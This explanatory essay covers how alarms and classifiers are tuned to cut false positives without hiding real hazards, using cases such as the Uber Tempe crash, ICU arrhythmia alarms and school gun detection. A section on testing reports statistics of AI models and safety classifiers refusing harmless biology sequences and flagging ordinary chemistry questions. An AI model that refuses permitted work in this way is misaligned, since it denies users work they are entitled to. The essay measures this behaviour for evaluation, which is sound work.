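| Alarm | Low-altitude warning, approach radar |
| Reason | In April 2027, 21 of the 26 warnings per day came from normal approaches to runway 24; controllers checked all of them against radar recordings |
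| Cause | The software does not allow for aircraft levelling off before the ridge |
| Repair | New software that uses the published approach path, due 14 June 2027 |
| Scope | Predictive warnings only, for aircraft approaching runway 24, in a box 2 miles by 1 mile over the ridge, when visibility is at least 5 miles |
| What still sounds | All warnings for aircraft already too low; all predictive warnings outside the box or in poorer visibility |
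| What it may hide | Up to 30 seconds' notice that an aircraft is descending towards the ridge |
| Compensating measure | A controller checks each aircraft's altitude one mile before the ridge and calls the tower if it is low; a second controller takes over this check in heavy traffic |
| Owner | J. Moreno, approach control manager |
| Approval | L. Grant, regional safety manager |
| Start and expiry | 3 May to 2 July 2027; the software then restores the warning automatically |
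| Notice | Briefings for approach and tower controllers at each shift change; written notice to pilots and airlines |
| Software changes | Any new version cancels the suppression until the owner and the safety manager approve it again |
| Challenge tests | Before the start and every two weeks, technicians replay radar tracks of low aircraft inside and outside the box; a test flight checks the whole chain before the start and after each software change |
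| Early end | The new software passes the same tests, or an aircraft crosses the ridge too low without a timely warning |

The visibility condition keeps the full warning active when pilots are least likely to see the ridge. The tests inside and outside the box check that the software suppresses only what the record allows. If approach traffic becomes too heavy for anyone to check altitudes reliably, the compensating measure has failed and the owner should restore the warning without waiting for the expiry date.

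If no repair is planned, it may be better to review the suppression when an assumption behind it changes than on a set date. For the collision warning system, the record could have called for a review once the equipment could tell aircraft on the ground from aircraft in the air. The reviewers might still have kept the 900-foot limit, because an unnecessary instruction close to the ground can itself be dangerous. But they would have had to justify the limit for the equipment then in use, instead of carrying it over from an earlier generation.

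## How a classifier is made to ignore benign signals

If harmless inputs score above a classifier's threshold, developers can filter the alerts, as they would with any sensor, or change the model itself. Training the model can have the same effect as a filter, but unlike a filter, it doesn't leave a written rule that a reviewer can read.

Suppose a factory camera feeds a classifier trained to recognise smoke. A vent in one corner releases steam several times a day, and each time the classifier reports a fire. The developers could try six methods to stop these alerts. Each one is suppression unless the condition in the last column holds.

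| Method | What it can hide | When it is a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the score threshold | Hazards that look unlike the training examples | The old threshold did not suit the base rate or the cost of a miss |
| Require the detection to persist | Brief hazards, and the start of every hazard | Harmless signals always end sooner than any hazard that matters, and there is time to wait |
| Exempt certain inputs | Any hazard that fits the description of an exempt input | The description fits only the harmless source |
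| Let a second model veto alerts | Hazards that the second model takes for harmless | The second model has information that separates the two |
| Change the training weights | Hazards about which the model is least sure | The old weights misstated the base rate or the costs |
| Retrain on false alarms | Hazards that share the feature the model has learned to ignore | The model learns what separates the harmless case from the hazard |

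### Thresholds, delays and exemptions

Raising the threshold on a heat sensor makes it miss small fires, but raising the threshold on a classifier can make it miss large ones too. A classifier's score depends largely on how closely an input resembles the hazards in the training data, so a large fire can score low if its smoke is an unusual colour.

A persistence rule delays the system's response, and developers can calculate the delay as they would for any delay filter. With a classifier, they also have to decide what counts as the same detection. Suppose an object's label stays the same from one video frame to the next 70% of the time, and the rule requires the same label in five frames in a row. The chance that a given five consecutive frames qualify is 0.7⁴, or 24%. The system may detect the object in every frame and still keep restarting the count because the label changes. A rule that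 counts any obstacle, whatever its label, avoids this.

An exemption for the factory's vent could be narrow, covering only the steam, or broad enough to cover the whole corner. Some Ford and Lincoln vehicles had a very broad exemption in their adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. According to a 2025 investigation by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the sensors could falsely detect stationary objects at long distances, so Ford designed the cruise control to ignore any reported stationary object when the car was approaching at 62 mph or more.

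A car braking moderately (at 3 metres per second squared) needs about 130 metres to stop from 62 mph. The rule prevents needless braking in fast traffic, but a stopped car is also a stationary object. Because the rule doesn't distinguish false detections from real obstacles, it is suppression, and it applies at the speeds where a collision does the most damage.

### A second model and changed weights

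A second model can check each alert and cancel those it classifies as harmless. Suppose a smoke classifier detects 95% of fires, and a steam recogniser wrongly cancels 4% of the alerts for real fires. Together they detect about 91% of fires. The recogniser can never raise detection above 95%, because it can only cancel alerts. If both models use the same images, the recogniser is most likely to cancel alerts for fires that look like steam.

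A thermal camera could make the veto a repair by adding information about temperature. The developers could then also lower the smoke classifier's threshold. If the classifier then detects 99% of fires and the veto wrongly cancels 1% of those alerts, the two together detect about 98%. That is more than the classifier detected alone at its original threshold, and the thermal camera can still cancel most of the alerts for steam.

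Training weights work differently. During training, a program adjusts the model to reduce a total penalty for its errors. To discourage false alarms, developers can make errors on harmless examples count for more. Let p be the probability that an input is a hazard, given everything the model can detect in it. If hazards have weight a and harmless examples have weight b, a flexible model trained with the usual penalty will give the input a score of about

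ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

The score exceeds 0.5 when p, the probability of a hazard, is greater than b/(a + b), where a and b are the training weights on hazardous and harmless examples. With equal weights, the model raises an alert when a hazard is more likely than not. If harmless examples count ten times as much as hazardous ones, p has to exceed 10/11, or about 91%. The developers could have achieved almost the same result by keeping the weights equal and raising the alert threshold from 0.5 to 0.91. A reviewer would have found the new threshold in the settings, but might not think to look for a weight used months earlier in training.

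New weights can also correct scores that are too high because hazards were overrepresented in training. Developers often train on a set in which half of the examples are hazards, because real hazards are otherwise too rare to learn from. An input that is equally common among the hazards and the harmless examples then scores 0.5. If only 1 in 10,000 inputs in service is a hazard, the true probability that this input is a hazard is also 1 in 10,000. Weights that restore the real proportions correct the scores, and the developers can then set the threshold according to how much harm a miss would do.

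### Retraining and the shortcut problem

Retraining looks most like a repair because it changes the model rather than its output. Developers collect the alerts that the steam set off, label them harmless, and train the model again. What the model learns depends on what else those examples have in common.

In this invented set of eight video clips, the developers use clips 1 to 6 for training. The last two columns show how two possible rules would treat each clip.

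| Clip | Place | Does the cloud thin out within seconds? | Truth | Rule: ignore clouds at the vent | Rule: ignore clouds that thin out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | At the vent | Yes | Steam | Silent | Silent |
| 4, 5, 6 | Elsewhere | No | Smoke | Alert | Alert |
| 7 | At the vent | No | Smoke | Silent: missed fire | Alert |
| 8 | Elsewhere | Yes | Steam | Alert: false alarm | Silent |

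Both rules classify all six training clips correctly, so the training results cannot show which one the model has learned. Thinning out is a real difference between steam and smoke, so a model that uses it has been repaired. Location is what machine-learning researchers call a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the hazard itself. A model that uses location will ignore a fire at the vent. In that case, retraining has in effect exempted the whole corner without anyone deciding to do so.

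The rule based on place and the rule based on thinning out give different answers on clips 7 and 8, so those clips can show which rule the model uses. Adding such clips to the training data also makes the shortcut less useful, but a few may not be enough. If 1 in 100 smoke clips shows smoke at the vent, a model that ignores every cloud there can still get 99% of the smoke clips right. The new clips can also introduce another shortcut. If the developers film all their test smoke at night, the model may learn that a cloud at the vent matters only in the dark.

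Wrong labels damage the classifier more directly. If reviewers record every unexplained alert as false, some real hazards will enter the training data as harmless examples, and the model will learn to ignore others like them. Developers can remove a filter by deleting a rule, but to undo bad retraining they need to restore a copy of the old model or correct the labels and train again.

### The Tempe crash

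On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The main account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

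The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, and from a goal that depended on its classification, such as following the lane.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, describes three weaknesses in this design:

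- When an object's classification changed, the system stopped using its tracking history.
- An object classified as "other" had no goal. The system assumed it would stay where it was, and did not treat it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crossing had no explicit goal either, though the system could predict a path from the person's speed if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

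The table shows what the car recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle (radar) | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
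| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around it is no longer possible, and the system starts to suppress braking |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the car plans to slow down gradually |
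| 0.02 | 39 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but only predicted 1.2 seconds before impact that she would cross its path. Someone walking at a typical 1.4 metres a second moves only 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second, which is hard to distinguish from measurement error. In the 4.1 seconds between the radar detecting Herzberg and her entering the car's lane, the same person would move almost 6 metres. The system could have recognised that she was crossing the road if it had kept her earlier positions, but it discarded them each time it changed its classification of her.

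The NTSB lists the lack of provision for people away from crossings among the reasons the system did not predict her path. The effect of this omission is harder to assess, because the rule applied to objects classified as pedestrians and the system never classified her as one. If it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it might have predicted the crossing from her speed.

Uber had reason to expect people to cross there. Its operators told investigators that they encountered pedestrians away from crossings, and their training included such encounters. By the time of the crash, Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

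### One second of action suppression

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms, in which the system would detect a danger that did not exist and make an unnecessary extreme manoeuvre.

The delay applied only in an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking beyond either of two normal limits. These were a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, and deceleration increasing by 5 metres per second squared each second. In an emergency, the system held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the system gave no alert when the delay began.

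After one second, the system braked hard only if braking within the limits could prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even if hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

These rules conflicted. The delay began only when braking within the limits was already insufficient. If a real obstacle stayed in the car's path, the car would be closer to it a second later and would need to brake harder. So the car could brake hard after the delay only if the obstacle had moved or the system had revised its estimate. In most real emergencies, only the operator could have stopped the car.

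The recorded speeds can be used to estimate how much the delay mattered at Tempe. When suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. At the permitted rate of build-up, the brakes would have needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum, longer than the time left. Without the delay, but with the same limits, the car would have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. If braking had also built up four times as fast, as Uber later allowed, the speed would have been a little over 20 mph. These figures ignore any lag in the brakes. A slower car would also have given her slightly more time to get clear.

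Removing the delay alone would thus have done little, and an earlier prediction would have helped much more. From 45 mph, the car needed about 42 metres, or just over two seconds of travel, to stop within its normal limits. If the system had recognised that she was crossing while she was still at least that far away, it could have braked normally, and the suppression would never have started.

### The safeguards behind the delay

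Uber relied on the operator to compensate. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

The NTSB attributed the operator's long distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it seldom fails. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, so Uber had little information about whether operators were an effective safeguard.

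The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on and 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably a best case. But in a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, the standard car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

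### The NTSB's findings and the press report

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

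The board did not include action suppression in the probable cause. It accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action may be technically reasonable in an experimental system that is expected to make errors. It objected to combining this delay with a design that did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, which removed protection that other safeguards did not replace.

A different explanation had appeared in the press 18 months earlier. Meyer (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn’t Prevent the Deadly Arizona*, relayed a report by the technology news outlet The Information that Uber's software had dismissed objects in the car's path too readily. The report gave a plastic bag floating over the road as an example of such an object. Uber said it could not comment on the specifics during the investigation.

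Jalopnik's *Uber Self-Driving Car 'Detected' Pedestrian Killed In Crash, But Decided It Didn't* notes that The Information cited two unnamed people briefed on the matter. Meyer refers to Uber executives who spoke to the outlet, but in the passage that others quoted from the original report, an unnamed person describes what the executives believed, so the claim is second-hand.

According to the NTSB reports, the system tracked Herzberg until the impact but repeatedly misclassified her, and it delayed its response to every emergency. The reports do not describe any step in which the software judged her to be harmless debris. In *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth*, the blogger Brad Templeton concluded that the early leaks about the crash compared badly with the final report. Some commenters on his post defend The Information's account, arguing that a delay added because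 of false alarms is itself a form of tuning. Others reply that software which ignores plastic bags is different from software which delays braking for everything.

The NTSB describes faults in path prediction and in the response to emergencies, so developers would need to correct those. If the software had dismissed Herzberg as debris, they would instead need to correct how it separated debris from people. The NTSB's reports do not rule out that Uber had a debris filter, but they do not support the claim that one caused this crash.

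### Did unstable classification cause the false alarms?

The NTSB does not say what caused the false alarms that led Uber to add the delay. Unstable classification may have been one cause, but that is an inference.

The mechanism is plausible. Suppose the system correctly treats a roadside bin as stationary, then reclassifies it as a vehicle and discards its history. The system could assign the bin the goal of driving along the lane and might predict a collision with it, even though the bin will never move. It could no longer take into account that the bin had stayed in the same place for the past five seconds.

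The same loss of history could make a real emergency resemble a false one. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system detected a bicycle in its lane but had no history for it. Templeton made a similar point in May 2018 in *Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver and a timeline*, which he described as speculation. A bicycle that suddenly appears ahead, unconnected to the "car" previously detected in the next lane, has many features of a false positive.

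If the inference is correct, the delay treated a symptom of the same fault that kept the system from recognizing Herzberg as a hazard. In that case, keeping the tracking history would have reduced both false alarms and missed hazards. Uber could have tested this by replaying recordings of its false emergencies with the history kept and counting how many disappeared.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with these changes, among others.

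| Change | Type of remedy |
|---|---|
| The system keeps an object's earlier positions when its classification changes | Repair of path prediction |
| The system allows for pedestrians crossing anywhere | Repair of path prediction |
| Action suppression ends | Removal of a suppression |
| The car brakes hard even if it can only soften the impact, and braking can build up four times as fast | Removal of limits on the response |
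| Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking stay on | Return of a separate safeguard |
| Two operators ride in each car, and a camera system alerts them if the driver looks away for several seconds | Stronger compensating measure |

Uber later fixed the incompatibility with Volvo's system by moving its own radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on which system's braking command should take priority.

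Uber also removed the suppression in stages. According to the NTSB, it first shortened the delay to less than a second and tested the effect, then eliminated the delay. This approach is sensible whenever the original cause of a suppression is uncertain, because if false alarms returned at one stage, they would show that the repair was incomplete.

Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies afterwards. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the new tests were run on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. If the maximum deceleration was unchanged, the car could stop from that speed in about 11 metres, compared with 42 metres from 45 mph under the old limits. The system had to predict much less far ahead, so false emergencies should have been rarer even without the repairs. Uber had also made many changes at once, so it is unclear from the result which ones mattered.

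Uber tested the response to a real hazard by running the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. This was a useful challenge test, but it covered only one event, which the developers already knew in detail, and other pedestrians could look or behave differently.

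### Where the comparison with physical alarms weakens

A delay has the same basic drawback in a car as in a boiler alarm, because it hides real hazards that leave too little time to respond. Even a long hazard can leave too little time if the system recognises it late. Herzberg was on the road throughout the 5.6 seconds, but the system recognised the danger only for the last 1.2 seconds, and the delay used up most of that time. Developers who plan a delay therefore need to know how late the classifier recognises hazards as well as how long the hazards last.

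The comparison is weaker for diagnosis, because investigators at Fort Totten could trace the fault to an amplifier, while a learned model may have no equivalent part. Its response to steam can depend on millions of numerical weights that also determine its response to smoke, so correcting one response can alter the other. Like the Metro's repair at Rosslyn, retraining has the drawback of changing many parts at once.

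With software, unlike hardware, developers can keep an exact copy of the old model and run both versions on the same recordings, so any difference in the alerts comes from the model and not from the weather or the traffic. They can also train a third version the same way but without the new harmless examples, to check whether those examples made the difference. These tests narrow down what changed, but they don't explain what the model has learned.

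Some faults in a system that uses a classifier are outside the learned model. Uber's developers had chosen to drop an object's tracking history when its label changed, and they could find and replace that rule much as a technician replaces a relay. Once the system keeps the history, its path prediction no longer depends on the label staying the same.

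## Testing a classifier after its false positives have been cut

When a classifier raises fewer false positives after a change, its developers know only that it alerts less often. They still have to check that it recognises the hazards it recognised before. Six tests can do this, in the following order:

1. Report misses beside false positives, for the same version at the same settings.
2. Test separately the hazards that most resemble the harmless signals the classifier now ignores.
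3. Replay recordings of past real incidents.
4. Run the old and new versions side by side on the same inputs.
5. Audit a random sample of the alerts that the change suppresses.
6. Repeat the tests when the inputs change.

Developers can run the first three tests before release because those tests need only stored examples. A side-by-side run and an audit work best on inputs from real use, which include cases nobody thought to store.

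### Reporting both errors

*BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening biological designs for danger, shows that a low false-positive rate means little by itself. It tested three of Anthropic's Claude language models on toxin sequences and harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 never mistook a harmless sequence for a hazard, but it also passed every toxin. The only sequence it objected to was a harmless one that contained invalid characters.

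The other two models often refused to engage with a sequence at all.

| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Haiku looks best in the last column and worst in the one before it. Opus refused far fewer harmless sequences than Sonnet. It also refused slightly fewer toxins, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

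Evaluators also have to state how they count refusals, since a model that refuses to assess a sequence has not classified it as dangerous. In *BioFirewall*, the measured detection rate differs by about a factor of ten depending on whether refusals are excluded or counted as alerts.

Two versions of a classifier are easiest to compare if developers first set both thresholds to give the same false-positive rate. Any difference in misses then comes from the classifier, not the choice of threshold.

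### Hazards that resemble the exempted signals

An average can hide a failure that affects only one kind of hazard. Suppose developers retrain the smoke classifier from the previous section to ignore steam, then test it on 1,000 fires, 20 of which give off thin white smoke that looks like steam.

| Fires in the test | Missed before retraining | Missed after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 20 that look like steam | 2 (10%) | 18 (90%) |
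| 980 others | 18 (1.8%) | 18 (1.8%) |
| All 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 36 (3.6%) |

The change that ended the steam alerts raised the overall miss rate only from 2% to 3.6%, but the classifier now misses nearly every fire of one kind. Twenty examples are also too few to give much reassurance even if the classifier detects them all, because it could still miss up to about 14% of such fires. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes 300 tests for each kind of hazard.

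Harmless examples need the same treatment, because false positives cluster near the hazard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's classifiers for blocking dangerous requests to its models. They wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam for language models, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder science exam. Someone who asks advanced chemistry questions would therefore get false positives far more often than an average over all users suggests. At a fixed level of resistance to attack, larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors, so using a larger one was a repair.

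The choice of harmless examples can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested guardrails, which are classifiers that block harmful requests to an AI system. It scored each guardrail by the percentage of harmful requests it blocked minus the percentage of harmless requests it blocked. With ordinary harmless requests, one text guardrail scored 87 percentage points and another scored 80. With harmless requests chosen to be difficult, the first fell to 22 points and the second to 71.

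### Replaying incidents and running both versions

Developers can replay past incidents through the new version, as Uber did with the data from Tempe. If the new version misses an incident that the old one detected, they should find out why before release. Some recordings should be withheld from the developers until this test, because a classifier trained on a recording may recognise it but miss similar incidents.

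Most organisations have few real incidents to replay. If a classifier detects all ten that are replayed, this shows with 95% confidence only that its miss rate on similar incidents is below about 26%.

Real use supplies many more inputs. In a shadow deployment, the new version processes them without acting on its results while the old version stays in charge. Suppose the two versions of a classifier process the same inputs for a month, with these results:

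| | New version alerts | New version stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Old version alerts | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Old version stays silent | 500 | All other inputs |

Staff already deal with the 10,000 alerts that both versions of the classifier raise. They can check all 500 alerts that only the new version raises, which are either hazards the old version missed or new false alarms. The change suppresses the 50,000 alerts that only the old version raises, which are too many to check.

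Neither version alerts for anything in the last cell, so comparing the two won't reveal a hazard there. Finding one requires challenge tests or reports from outside the system.

### Auditing the suppressed alerts

To audit the 50,000 alerts that the change hides each month, reviewers check a random sample of 500. At three minutes each, this takes 25 hours. If one of the 500 turns out to be real, the best estimate is that the change hides about 100 real alerts a month, or 0.2% of the 50,000.

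The 95% range around that estimate is roughly 3 to 560. If only 3 of the 50,000 were real, the sample would have about a 3% chance of containing any of them. If 560 were real, the sample would contain five or six on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 2%. The result would be even less likely if the true number were outside this range.

If the audit finds no real alerts among the 500, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.6%, so up to about 300 real alerts may still be hidden each month, or ten a day. (This limit allows a 5% chance of error on one side, while the range of 3 to 560 allows 2.5% on each.)

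| Alerts checked | Real alerts found | Real alerts hidden per month |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | About 100 (3 to 560) |
| 500 | 0 | Up to about 300 |
| 5,000 | 0 | Up to about 30 |
| 6,000, at 500 a month for a year | 0 | Up to about 25, on average over the year |

Before the audit, the owner of the suppression should set a limit on hidden hazards. If the limit is 30 a month, 500 checks cannot show that the classifier meets it, even if they find no hazards. A year of monthly audits can, but the yearly average could hide a sudden change in one month.

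Testers also have to compare the number of real alerts hidden with the number that get through. If staff receive 900 real alerts a month and another 100 are hidden, the change suppresses 10% of the real alerts. With the range of 3 to 560 hidden alerts, the true share could be anywhere from 0.3% to 38%.

Checking the most suspicious cases first is good for finding examples to learn from, but a random sample is better for estimating how many real alerts are left. Suppose reviewers divide the 50,000 cases into 5,000 that scored just below the new threshold and 45,000 that scored well below it, and check 250 from each group. They will probably find more real alerts than in a random sample of 500. But if they find none among the 250 from the larger group, up to 540 could remain there, compared with up to 300 in the whole set if a random sample of 500 had contained none.

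The calculation assumes that reviewers judge every alert correctly. If they recognise only half of the real ones, the estimate doubles to 200. An organisation can measure what share they recognise by mixing alerts already known to be real into the sample without telling the reviewers which they are. If reviewers also mistake 1 in 500 harmless alerts for real ones, they will report an average of one real alert in a sample of 500 that contains none, so a second person should check every alert the first calls real.

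### When the inputs change

These results apply only to the inputs the developers tested. With a new camera, a different season or a new group of users, hazards can look different from the earlier ones, or more of them can resemble something the classifier ignores.

A rise in the number of suppressed alerts can be an early sign of a problem. If a filter that usually hides 50,000 alerts a month hides 80,000, the cause may be more steam or a developing fault whose signals the filter discards. Reviewers should take an extra sample from the days or places where the increase occurred. A steady number is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a few hundred new hazards would barely alter a total of 50,000.

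### The 2015 heart-monitor challenge

*The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes a public competition on false heart-rhythm alarms, with a hidden test set and a score that counted both false positives and false negatives. The team collected 1,250 alarms from intensive care monitors by three major manufacturers, at four hospitals in the United States and Europe. Each alarm warned of one of five life-threatening rhythms, such as a stopped heart. At least two experts reviewed every alarm, and the set included an alarm only if a two-thirds majority agreed on whether it was true or false.

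Teams received 750 alarms for training. The organisers kept the other 500, of which 343 were false and 157 true, and ran each team's program on them. They scored it as follows, where TP and TN are true and false alarms that the program classified correctly, FP is false alarms it let through and FN is true alarms it suppressed:

score = 100 × (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN).

Suppressing a true alarm counted five times as heavily as letting a false one sound. Under this rule, a program that let every alarm sound would score about 31, and one that silenced them all would score about 30. If both errors had counted equally, silencing every alarm would have scored 69, because most of the alarms were false.

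The challenge had two events. In the real-time event, programs could use only data from before the alarm. The winning entry, by Plešinger and colleagues, suppressed 88% of false alarms and 8% of true ones, for a score of 81.39. In the retrospective event, programs could also use the 30 seconds after the alarm. The winning entry, by Fallet and colleagues, suppressed 80% of false alarms and 1% of true ones, for a score of 85.04.

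These results came from different teams, although the review *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* describes them as if one algorithm had improved when given more time. Fallet's own real-time entry suppressed 6% of true alarms, so the extra data still seem to have helped.

Plešinger's team came second in the retrospective event with 84.96, nearly tying for first, although it suppressed 5% of true alarms instead of 1%. The next table shows the scores recalculated with other weights, using the published rates and assuming the full test set's mix of true and false alarms.

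| Retrospective program | True alarm counts once | Five times | Fifty times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plešinger (suppresses 88% of false alarms, 5% of true) | 90 | 85 | 51 |
| Fallet (suppresses 80% of false alarms, 1% of true) | 86 | 85 | 75 |
| Silence every alarm | 69 | 30 | 4 |
| Let every alarm sound | 31 | 31 | 31 |

The tie therefore depends on counting one missed cardiac arrest as five false alarms. A hospital that considers a missed arrest worse than that, as most presumably would, should strongly prefer Fallet's program.

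The 1% figure is imprecise. Only half of the 500 test recordings included the extra 30 seconds, so that event had perhaps 78 true alarms, and 1% of them is a single alarm. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to about 7%.

Waiting also delays the alarm. The US standard for heart monitors requires the alarm to sound within 10 seconds of the event that triggers it, and waiting another 30 seconds could extend that to 40 seconds. Clifford and colleagues thought the delay might be clinically acceptable, but called this debatable.

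Among the best entries, ventricular tachycardia was the hardest of the five rhythms to classify. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* describes an older filter with the same weakness. The filter compared heart-rhythm alarms with the patient's blood pressure and removed 59.7% of the false ones. It also suppressed 9.4% of the true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, but none for the other rhythms.

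Even a hidden test set loses some of its value with use. As Clifford, Silva and colleagues explain in *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (2015), the competition's web page, each team could submit up to 15 entries and received scores from the hidden set. A team that keeps the best-scoring of 15 versions is partly choosing the luckiest. The organisers warned of a similar problem in their own work. They got the highest scores of all, 84.26 and 87.04, by combining the votes of the 13 best programs, but they had used the test data to choose the number 13.

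The set also leaves out the alarms that experts could not agree on, which are probably the hardest, and any dangerous rhythm that did not trigger the monitor's alarm. Later research has provided little independent confirmation. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, a systematic review, lists 28 publications on reducing false rhythm alarms, 20 of which came from the challenge and its single set of recordings.

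### Gun detection in schools

Some US schools use classifiers that search security-camera video for guns. In 2025, one of these products, made by Omnilert, failed to raise an alarm for a gunman in one incident and raised a false alarm for a student with a bag of crisps in another.

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed one student and wounded another before killing himself. The school's Omnilert gun-detection system was running but did not detect the gun. The district said the gunman was too far from the cameras, and Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible (Musa, 2025, *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*). More specifically, the company said he did not brandish it in view of the cameras that were running gun detection (Undark, 2026, *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons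 Detection, Questions Persist*).

If that is right, the classifier never had an image to classify, and no change to its threshold or training would have helped. The students were still unprotected, but a miss rate that covers only guns in front of a working camera omits this kind of failure. A challenge test therefore has to include places where cameras are absent or not connected to the software. Omnilert has since recommended enabling detection on all eligible cameras where feasible. WPLN's *He survived the Antioch High shooting* reports that the district has added the software to more cameras and installed a second detection system. It also reports the company's point that the same camera did alert when police officers drew their guns after the shooting, which shows that the camera and software worked, though only for guns in plain view.

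The chief executive told Musa that the system usually starts an emergency response less than 20 seconds after detecting a weapon. If the gun had first come into view with the first shot, the shooting could have been over before the response began.

The false alarm occurred on 20 October 2025 at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. A 16-year-old, Taki Allen, had put an empty crisp packet in his pocket after football practice. The Baltimore Banner reported that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun* gives the official timeline.

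| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The system sends an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | School safety officials and a police department representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon |

The human reviewers corrected the classifier's error within two minutes, but the police still came because the alert had also reached the principal. An evaluation that counted errors only after review would have recorded this alert as a success. The false-positive rate that matters to students is how often false alerts bring the police.

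The right retraining depends on what caused the false alarm. According to EssentiallySports' *Did an AI Weapons Detection System at a Baltimore County High School* (2026), a state investigation concluded that the system had classified a student's hand gesture as a threat. If so, adding pictures of crisp packets to the training data would not correct the fault. Adding many pictures of unarmed people making that gesture might cause the classifier to miss someone holding a real gun the same way.

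These two incidents show that both errors happen, but not how often. Calculating the false-positive rate requires the number of harmless scenes the cameras recorded, and calculating the miss rate requires the number of times someone showed a gun. This kind of information is missing for other products too. In Florida, a school went into lockdown after a ZeroEyes system mistook a clarinet for a gun, even though the company has human analysts confirm each alert. Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, notes that ZeroEyes has published little about its accuracy.

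Baltimore's city schools do have a count, though for a different technology, Evolv's walk-through scanners. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that about 30% of the 14,000 entries each morning set off an alert. That is roughly 750,000 alerts over a 180-day school year. The schools found no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in the next. An official suggested that the scanners were deterring students from bringing weapons. The schools would also have found few weapons if students had other reasons for not bringing them, or if the scanners missed them. Sending staff through with harmless replica weapons would help show whether the scanners miss weapons.

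### Blocked and missed requests to AI models

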